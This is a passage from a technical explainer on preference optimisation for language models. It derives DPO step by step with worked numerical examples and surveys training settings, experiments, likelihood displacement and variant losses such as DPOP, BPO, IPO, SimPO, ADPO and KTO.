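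Fresh labels address the cause more directly because they cover the policy's current responses. *DeepSeekMath* describes generating new training data from the current policy and continuing to train the reward model on it, with 10% of older data mixed in. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total movement into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same diminishing gains in experiments.

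New labels may also help only briefly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned to predict the numerical scores of a stronger expert model. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust. Its scores also agreed better with the expert's, so a developer can compare reward models by their agreement with the expert on fresh samples before starting an expensive run.

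Another option is to change what the reward measures. A rubric replaces one overall score with specific questions, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's main side effect. This makes errors easier to find, but a judge still has to answer the questions, and the policy can learn to satisfy their wording. For mathematics, a program can give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes for GRPO. If two of eight responses to a prompt are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The policy has no learned score to exploit, but the check ignores everything except the final answer.

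### What reinforcement learning requires of a model

In reinforcement learning, the reward need not be differentiable, so it can come from a neural network, a program or a laboratory instrument. The requirements on the model being trained are stricter, because it must generate responses fast enough to produce a great many of them, and some must be better than others.

Optimising against a reward model usually requires the probability of each generated response as well as its score. The policy gradient contains log π(y | x), PPO and GRPO divide the current probability by an earlier one, and the KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model. A left-to-right language model computes the log-probability of a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Diffusion models have no such sum, so reinforcement learning needs a substitute for the probability. Best-of-n sampling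 needs only responses and scores, but it leaves the model unchanged and has to generate and score n responses for every request.

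## Deriving and running direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning approaches the best policy for the shared objective over many rounds of sampling and scoring. But the objective also has an exact solution, which earlier researchers had derived. Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to rewrite the reward in terms of the policy, so that training on preference pairs could adjust the policy directly.

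### From the objective to the loss in four steps

The first step is to solve the objective. The prompt stays the same throughout the derivation, so the formulas below leave it out. For any one prompt, the objective is an average over the policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

Take each response's probability under the reference model and multiply it by exp(r/β), which is larger for responses with higher rewards. The results do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum, $Z$. This gives a new probability distribution:

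$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

With a little algebra, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

This formula is hard to use directly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ different strings of 100 tokens.

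The second step is to invert the solution. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The third step is to put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z, and it cancels:

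$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

The fourth step replaces the unknown π* with the policy being trained, π, and chooses its parameters to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice:

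$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with a different formula for the reward. That formula is DPO's implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

A response has a positive implicit reward if the policy is more likely than the reference model to produce it, and a negative one if the policy is less likely to.

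Writing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn, at least in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, then any reward function has exactly one equivalent of this form, and the two differ only by a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither the judges' choices nor the best policy. The same cancellation works for full rankings of several responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry, but developers seldom use that version.

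### Checking the derivation on the toy case

In the toy case with beta at 1, the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities for A, B and C by 1, 2.718 and 7.389, giving 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. Their sum, 2.793, is Z, and dividing each product by Z gives the best policy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
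| Implicit reward, β = 1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.5 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0.69 |

With beta at 1, this is the policy that reinforcement learning reached with the true rewards. Each implicit reward is lower than the true one by β log Z, which is 1.03, but the gaps between the implicit rewards are correct, with C exactly 2 above A. Halving beta moves the policy much further towards C, but the gap between C and A is still 2, because the larger change in the log ratios makes up for the smaller beta.

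### One training example

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-likelihood of −42 to the preferred response in a preference pair and −40 to the rejected one. Partway through training, the policy assigns them −41 and −43, respectively. Beta is 0.1.

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the reference model | −42 | −40 |
| Log-likelihood under the policy | −41 | −43 |
| Log ratio | 1 | −3 |
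| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The difference between the implicit rewards, called the margin, is 0.4. Under the policy's implicit rewards, a judge would choose the preferred response with probability σ(0.4) = 0.599, so the loss is −log 0.599 = 0.513. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693 for every pair.

The gradient of the loss shows how the next update will change the policy:

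$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \Big[ \nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l) \Big]$$

(The appendix of the original paper swaps the two responses inside the weight, but the main text has it right.)

Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response and the second lowers that of the rejected response. Because the reference model is frozen, it contributes no gradient and affects only the weight.

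The weight is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. Here it is σ(−0.4) = 0.401, down from 0.5 at the start. It would be 0.599 if the margin were −0.4, and only 0.018 if the margin were 4. As in reward modelling, training therefore concentrates on wrongly ordered pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also tested an older method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without such a weight. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. The unlikelihood loss keeps decreasing as a rejected response becomes less probable, even when that response is already very improbable.

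Beta appears twice in the gradient, once as a multiplier and once inside the weight. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the policy's odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the reference model's. Over 200 tokens, this averages only 0.1 in log-probability per token. With beta at 0.01, the same margin requires a log-likelihood change ten times as large, so the pair would keep changing the policy for much longer.

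The weight also explains how DPO can learn the correct gap from noisy labels. In the toy case, judges choose C over A 88.1% of the time. When the margin reaches 2, each of these pairs has a weight of 0.119, while each pair in which A won has a weight of 0.881. Frequency times weight is then 0.881 × 0.119 for both kinds of pair, so their effects cancel and the policy stops changing. A real dataset usually has only one label per pair. Unless similar pairs push the policy the other way, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the policy can move well past the best policy.

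### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends on changes relative to the reference model, so a policy can reduce it while still assigning the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In the example above, suppose the policy had left the preferred response's log-probability at −42 and lowered the rejected one's from −40 to −41. The margin would be 0.1 and the loss would have fallen to 0.644, but the policy would still be *e* times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one.

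Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make this the basis of a criticism of the derivation. The best policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one only if

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly, the KL penalty outweighs the difference in reward. In the toy case this happens for C and A when beta is above 2.18. With beta at 3, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.382, 0.320 and 0.298, so A, the worst response, remains the most likely.

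The algebra doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. With beta at 3, the implicit rewards of C and A still differ by exactly 2, and RLHF with the true rewards would arrive at the same policy, which they themselves describe as the optimal trade-off for RLHF. Their argument does show that the shared objective may not give developers what they want when the reference model is poor, and that a low DPO loss doesn't prove that the policy prefers the better response.

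The loss also does not determine the absolute probabilities of the responses. If the preferred response's log-probability had fallen from −42 to −45 and the rejected one's from −40 to −47, the margin would again be 0.4. Researchers call a drop in the preferred response's probability like this one likelihood displacement.

### Setting up a run

Developers normally use the SFT model as both the starting policy and the reference model. If another model wrote the responses, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, so that it assigns the responses a higher probability.

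When preference training has several stages, the reference model usually changes between them. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes training agents first on safety and then on helpfulness, using the model from the safety stage as the reference for the helpfulness stage. The penalty then discourages the model from losing its safe behaviour, whereas a penalty based on the original model would have pulled it back towards unsafe behaviour.

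Before training starts, a program can run the reference model once over the dataset and store its log-probabilities for the two responses in each pair, such as the −42 and −40 in the example. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this method, which avoids keeping the reference model in memory during training. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, estimates that it halves peak memory use. Each training step then takes a batch of pairs, adds up the policy's log-probabilities for the tokens in each response, looks up the stored values and updates the policy.

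### Beta, learning rate and number of epochs

DPO works best with low learning rates. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports much better results with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) was trained with a DPO rate one-twentieth of its rate for supervised fine-tuning. The table compares these settings with the original DPO settings, the defaults in Hugging Face's widely used open-source *DPO Trainer*, and the settings for the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models.

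| Source | Beta | Learning rate | Pairs per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 |
| Hugging Face | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 per device |
| *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 |
| *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* | 5, length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 |
| *Apertus 1.5* | 25, length-normalised | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 |

The last two values of beta look much larger because those projects used a variant of the loss that divides each log ratio by the length of the response. For a response of 250 tokens, a length-normalised beta of 25 has the same effect as an ordinary beta of 0.1, and 5 is equivalent to 0.02. Both projects trained for one epoch (one pass through the data), while Hugging Face's default is three.

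According to Lambert, beta and the dataset determine the final KL divergence in DPO, because training moves directly toward the solution they imply. That holds if training reaches that solution, but in practice developers stop after one or a few epochs, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect how far the policy moves.

Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with almost no tuning, but more recent evidence suggests that tuning matters a great deal. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen 3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of beta and learning rate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they estimated that training with the best combination would produce a model that beat the SFT model in 73.3% of comparisons and beat the model trained with the worst combination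 in 84.5%. The worst combinations made the model worse than the SFT model it started from.

The DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the best settings. The combination with the lowest loss performed, on average, about halfway between the best and the worst, and for the smallest model it was the worst on chat tests. This is partly because changing beta changes the scale of the loss, but the loss was unreliable even when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same beta. The best settings also depended on the goal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for tests of knowledge and reasoning was five times the best rate for chat.

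Good settings also didn't reliably carry over to other models or datasets. Combinations that worked well for the two smallest models tended to work badly for the three largest. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best of nine shared combinations on one dataset was the worst on another. Short trial runs on the target model were more useful, since the ranking of the combinations after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. On their main dataset, the best beta for overall performance was always 0.01, the lowest value in the shared grid, so a lower one might have been better.

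### Memory and compute compared with PPO

PPO can need four large models in memory at once. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, or just the policy if the program has stored the reference log-likelihoods. DPO also avoids generating text during training, which is slow because a model must produce a response one token at a time but can score an existing one in a single pass.

Generating responses during training can require much more hardware, as in the *Apertus 1.5* project, which compared two forms of DPO but did not use PPO. Offline DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model used 16 computing nodes and about 246,000 stored pairs. Online DPO generated eight new responses to each prompt and had an AI judge score them. It used 128 nodes for training and another 16 for the judge.

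Offline DPO needs less compute than online DPO but could not fully replace it. The 8-billion-parameter SFT model scored 80.2 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Offline DPO left that score almost unchanged at 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. But online DPO alone made the 70-billion-parameter model's responses short and brittle, so the team trained that model with offline DPO first.

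### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward and labelled all six pairs of continuations for each opening, giving 150,000 pairs.

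Because the true reward was known, they could measure how well each method solved the shared objective. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, measuring reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the whole difference, and PPO must have been optimising the objective less effectively.

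The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The starting model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. At temperature zero, PPO's best setting, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. PPO's performance fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's was more stable. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

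When people directly compared Reddit summaries from the two policies, they preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when asked to value conciseness, but only 47% of the time when asked simply which summary covered the important points better. DPO's advantage was therefore modest, and one of the three measurements favoured PPO.

The third task was to generate single replies in a dialogue, using Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. No suitable SFT model existed, so the team fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred replies to make a reference model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred replies in the test data when GPT-4 was the judge. DPO did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score.

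On this task, the team could not find a prompt or temperature at which an existing PPO model beat the base Pythia model, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. Overall, the experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could match or beat the PPO implementations available at the time. They did not show that it would beat a well-tuned PPO system on larger models.

### What the derivation assumes

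The derivation is exact, but it depends on five assumptions:

1. **Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.** The third step uses it to turn a difference in rewards into the probability of a choice. If preferences form a cycle, no implicit reward can reproduce them.
2. **The KL-penalised objective is the right goal.** The derivation takes the reference model, beta and the form of the penalty as given. A policy can be optimal for this objective and still favour a bad response that the reference model strongly favoured.
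3. **The policy can represent the optimum.** The algebra allows any probability for any response, but a real network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses. Under misspecification, DPO and RLHF can arrive at different policies even with unlimited data.
4. **The data cover the relevant responses.** The loss constrains only the responses in the preference pairs, and it needs enough labels to reveal how often judges prefer each one.
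5. **Both models can compute the exact log-likelihood of a fixed sequence.** The loss needs four such numbers for every pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and a diffusion model can only estimate them.

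## Diagnosing faults in DPO training and choosing a variant

During a DPO run, the loss can fall and the margin can grow while the policy gets worse. Most variants of DPO change its loss to prevent one fault, so a developer needs to know which fault a run has before choosing a variant. In the formulas below, $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards, so the ordinary DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m).

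### Likelihood displacement

The margin can grow in three ways, which the DPO loss does not distinguish. Both responses can become more probable, with the preferred one rising faster. Both can become less probable, with the rejected one falling faster. Or the preferred response's probability can hold steady or rise while the rejected one's falls, which is what developers want.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, worked out when each one happens. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each of them fastest. After a small DPO step on one pair, the log-likelihoods change in proportion to

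$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_l\|^2$$

In the first formula, $\|s_w\|^2$ is the direct effect of raising the preferred response, and $s_w \cdot s_l$ is the side effect of lowering the rejected one. The two gradients usually point in similar directions, so lowering one response tends to lower the other. Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 1.2, so the preferred response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both fall, but the margin grows by 0.85.

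Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived the same condition and tracked it in a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The preferred responses' log-likelihood rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that take images as well as text, where the preferred responses' implicit reward declined sharply after step 1,000. In the logs, the preferred responses' implicit reward peaks and declines, or drops below zero, while the margin keeps rising, so the problem isn't visible in a plot of the margin alone.

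When the preferred response loses probability, other responses must gain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

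| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |

The last row is benign, but in the others the model moved towards an answer that contradicts the preferred one. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred with a single prompt and one-token responses, and in models that had skipped SFT.

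Razin and colleagues explain the result through the vectors that a language model stores for its tokens. The model scores a candidate token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector. A DPO step mostly raises tokens whose vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In an invented example, the first number in each vector measures how negative a word is and the second how ordinary it is. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting the rejected "Never" from the preferred "No" gives (−1, 1), and multiplying each word's vector by this gives 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, adding these numbers to their scores changes the probabilities to 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. Because "Never" is more negative than "No", training the model away from "Never" also makes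 "Yes" more likely.

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused 74.4% of a set of unsafe requests, and tried to make it refuse more. They sampled two responses to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a reward model had picked the better one. In these pairs, which resemble "No" against "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other and made compliance more probable.

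### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

Computing gradients for every pair would be slow, so Razin and colleagues devised a cheaper measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the model's internal vector at one position in the text. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Then

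$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but with the sign reversed. A high score therefore predicts that the probability of the preferred response will fall. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If $H_l$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The model can score a whole dataset in one pass without any training.

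To test the score, the team trained three models on sets of 512 preference pairs from different parts of its range. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and this held without exception on UltraFeedback. On the lowest-scoring sets, the probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, and neither did a comparison of only the final hidden embeddings.

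In the refusal experiment, the researchers ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which increased the refusal rate. Adding an imitation term to the loss on the full dataset also kept the refusal rate from dropping, but raised it less, probably because the imitation term only counteracts the harmful gradients, whereas filtering removes them. Filtering also leaves mostly pairs with one refusal and one compliant response, in which the intended difference is clear.

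The result doesn't mean that developers should routinely discard 95% of their data. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well in this experiment, though the refusal rate fell when more was kept. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is probably often benign in general chat training, where DPO has worked well. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO, which uses the difficult pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of discarding them. MixDPO beat DPO with an imitation term on UltraFeedback, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

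### Losses that protect the preferred response

Other fixes keep the data and change the loss. In the last section's worked example, two policies had the same margin and the same DPO loss, 0.513. One had implicit rewards of 0.1 for the preferred response and −0.3 for the rejected one. The other had −0.3 and −0.7, so the preferred response had become less probable.

The imitation term adds the SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight λ:

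$$-\log \sigma(m) - \lambda \log \pi(y_w)$$

This keeps every assumption of DPO and adds the assumption that the preferred response is worth imitating, which is false when both responses in a pair are bad.

DPO-Positive (DPOP), by Pal and colleagues, acts only when the preferred response has fallen below its starting probability:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_w))\big)$$

With λ at 5, the first policy's loss remains 0.513 but the second's rises to 1.387. DPOP keeps DPO's preference pairs, reference model and logistic function, but it breaks the Bradley-Terry derivation's requirement that the loss depend only on the margin.

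Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace the margin with whichever is smaller, the preferred response's gain or the rejected one's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\min(\hat r(y_w),\, -\alpha\, \hat r(y_l))\big)$$

The constant α, which is at most 1, sets the weight given to suppressing the rejected response. With α at 1, the minimum for the second policy is −0.3, so the next update aims only to raise the preferred response. BPO keeps the reference model and the pairs but drops the Bradley-Terry margin.

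Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 maths model and averaged its accuracy on five benchmarks. DPO scored 41.0%, DPOP 44.9% and BPO 46.7%. BPO's lead over DPO is therefore 5.7 points, not the 11.7 stated in the abstract, which is its gain over the base model. In the ablations, BPO scored 46.7% with a hinge loss but 44.5% with DPO's logistic function, slightly below DPOP. An SFT version of the same base model scored 44.4%, so most of BPO's gain over DPO only recovered the accuracy that SFT had already reached.

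Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, can be added to many existing losses. Write $d_w$ for the weight a loss puts on raising the preferred response, $d_l$ for the weight on lowering the rejected one, and ρ for the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If ρ is positive, the preferred response holds or rises while the rejected one falls or holds only when

$$\rho\, \frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}$$

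In the earlier example with lengths of 1 and 1.5, this range is 1.2 to 1.875. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses fall. Reward calibration rescales the two gradients to make the ratio $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, which is 1.5 here. The preferred response then rises by 0.24 and the rejected one falls by 0.37. The loss and its assumptions about judges stay the same.

Calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 for Mistral 7B. Most other methods scored about 36 on that model without calibration, so the original DPO run had probably failed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, where DPO had trained normally, the gain was only 0.5 points. Calibration looks most useful as a safeguard against failed runs, and on Mistral it added less than half an hour to a training time of 11 hours.

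Jian and colleagues combine SFT and DPO in a single objective, with a further penalty when the rejected response has the larger gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}) + \gamma \max(0, \|s_l\| - \|s_w\|)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}$ is the lowest SFT loss the model could reach by adjusting its main weights, while small add-on weights learn the preferences. The method still uses the Bradley-Terry model and the reference model. On school maths problems, ordinary DPO cut the small Qwen model's accuracy from 44.3% after SFT to 35.4%, while this method raised it to 49.3%.

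Their work also helps explain where the lost probability goes. They trained the same model on right and wrong answers to "11 × 12 = ?", leaving out the response that had originally been most probable. DPO made the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, as intended, but it also made the omitted response more probable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern, "squeezing", in which probability concentrates on outputs the model already favours while both responses in the pair become less probable. It also warns of "valley collapse", where training makes already improbable responses much less probable.

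Other recent fixes start from different diagnoses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the fault to the implicit reward not accounting for responses outside the pair, and adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the shared objective. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids a margin loss on unsuitable pairs and searches for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on different models and datasets, so there is no reliable ranking. Checking the data for near-identical pairs and adding an imitation term are the easiest fixes to try.

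### Near-certain labels and IPO

When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss can keep falling as the margin grows, because the Bradley-Terry model gives a 100% win rate only when the reward gap is infinite. Raising beta slows the margin's growth but doesn't stop it, since a large enough reward gap outweighs any KL penalty.

In the logs, the margin keeps increasing even after the policy orders nearly all training pairs correctly. The training loss approaches zero, while the loss on held-out pairs may start to rise.

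Identity preference optimisation (IPO), by Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a target. In the form used by Raheja and Pochhi, the loss is

$$(m - 1)^2$$

Once the margin passes 1, the gradient reverses and shrinks it. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1 means the policy's odds of the preferred response against the rejected one are about 22,000 times the reference model's. The table shows where each loss settles for a single pair that many judges have labelled.

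| Share of judges choosing the better response | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 88.1% | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 100% | No limit | 1.0 |

IPO keeps the pairs, the reference model and the KL penalty but changes the Bradley-Terry step, so that its margin tracks the win rate instead of the log-odds. It still depends only on the margin, so it doesn't prevent displacement, and Razin and colleagues found similar failures with it. It also gives every pair with a single label the same target, whether the preferred response is slightly or much better. In Sun and colleagues' maths tests, IPO scored 43.1%, about two points above DPO.

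### Length bias

DPO's implicit reward sums log ratios over all the tokens in a response. If the policy raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 400-token response gains four times as much implicit reward as a 100-token one. The policy can therefore increase the margin more easily when the preferred response is long. If preferred responses are longer on average than rejected ones, as they often are with AI judges, the policy can learn to write longer responses that are no better.

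If DPO is teaching the model to write longer responses rather than better ones, newly generated responses keep getting longer during training while the length-corrected win rate stays flat. The margin and the loss don't show this fault because they are computed on stored responses, whose lengths are fixed.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), by Meng and colleagues, uses the average log-probability per token, with no reference model:

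$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is the target margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the rejected one has 50 with an average of −0.8. The totals are −100 and −40, so the preferred response's total is 60 lower, but its average is 0.3 higher. With beta at 2 and γ at 0.5, the number inside the logistic function is 0.1. SimPO still trains on pairs and uses a shifted version of the Bradley-Terry model, but it drops the KL penalty. A developer who wants to keep the reference model can divide DPO's log ratios by length, as the Apertus and Gamayun projects did.

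Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change the unit of comparison. DPO adds up the differences between the two responses' log ratios and then applies the logistic function once. Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) applies it at each position $i$ and adds up the results:

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid y_{w,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid y_{w,<i})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid y_{l,<i})}\right)$$

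If the differences at two positions are 3 and −2, DPO computes a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. ADPO adds the losses at each position, 0.049 + 2.127 = 2.176, so a large gain at one token can't make up for a shortfall at another. It keeps the reference model and the KL penalty but applies the Bradley-Terry model to every partial response. This is a strong assumption, since judges see only complete responses and the tenth token of one may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other.

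Developers can also use ADPO, which splits each response into a fixed number of segments and applies the logistic function to each one. With one segment, it is ordinary DPO. With 256, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 64.4% under DPO to 68.1%, and three other models gained 1.1 to 2.2 points. The preferred responses' log-likelihood also stayed higher during training than under DPO. On general chat, ADPO's length-corrected win rate was 45.8% with 128 segments and 44.6% with 256, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. Oi and colleagues do not present ADPO as a cure for length bias, and a developer whose main problem is verbosity has better reason to try a length-normalised loss first.

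### Ratings without pairs

Many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. DPO can't use such a rating unless another response to the same prompt got the opposite one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs no pairs. Its name refers to the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. The loss for one response is

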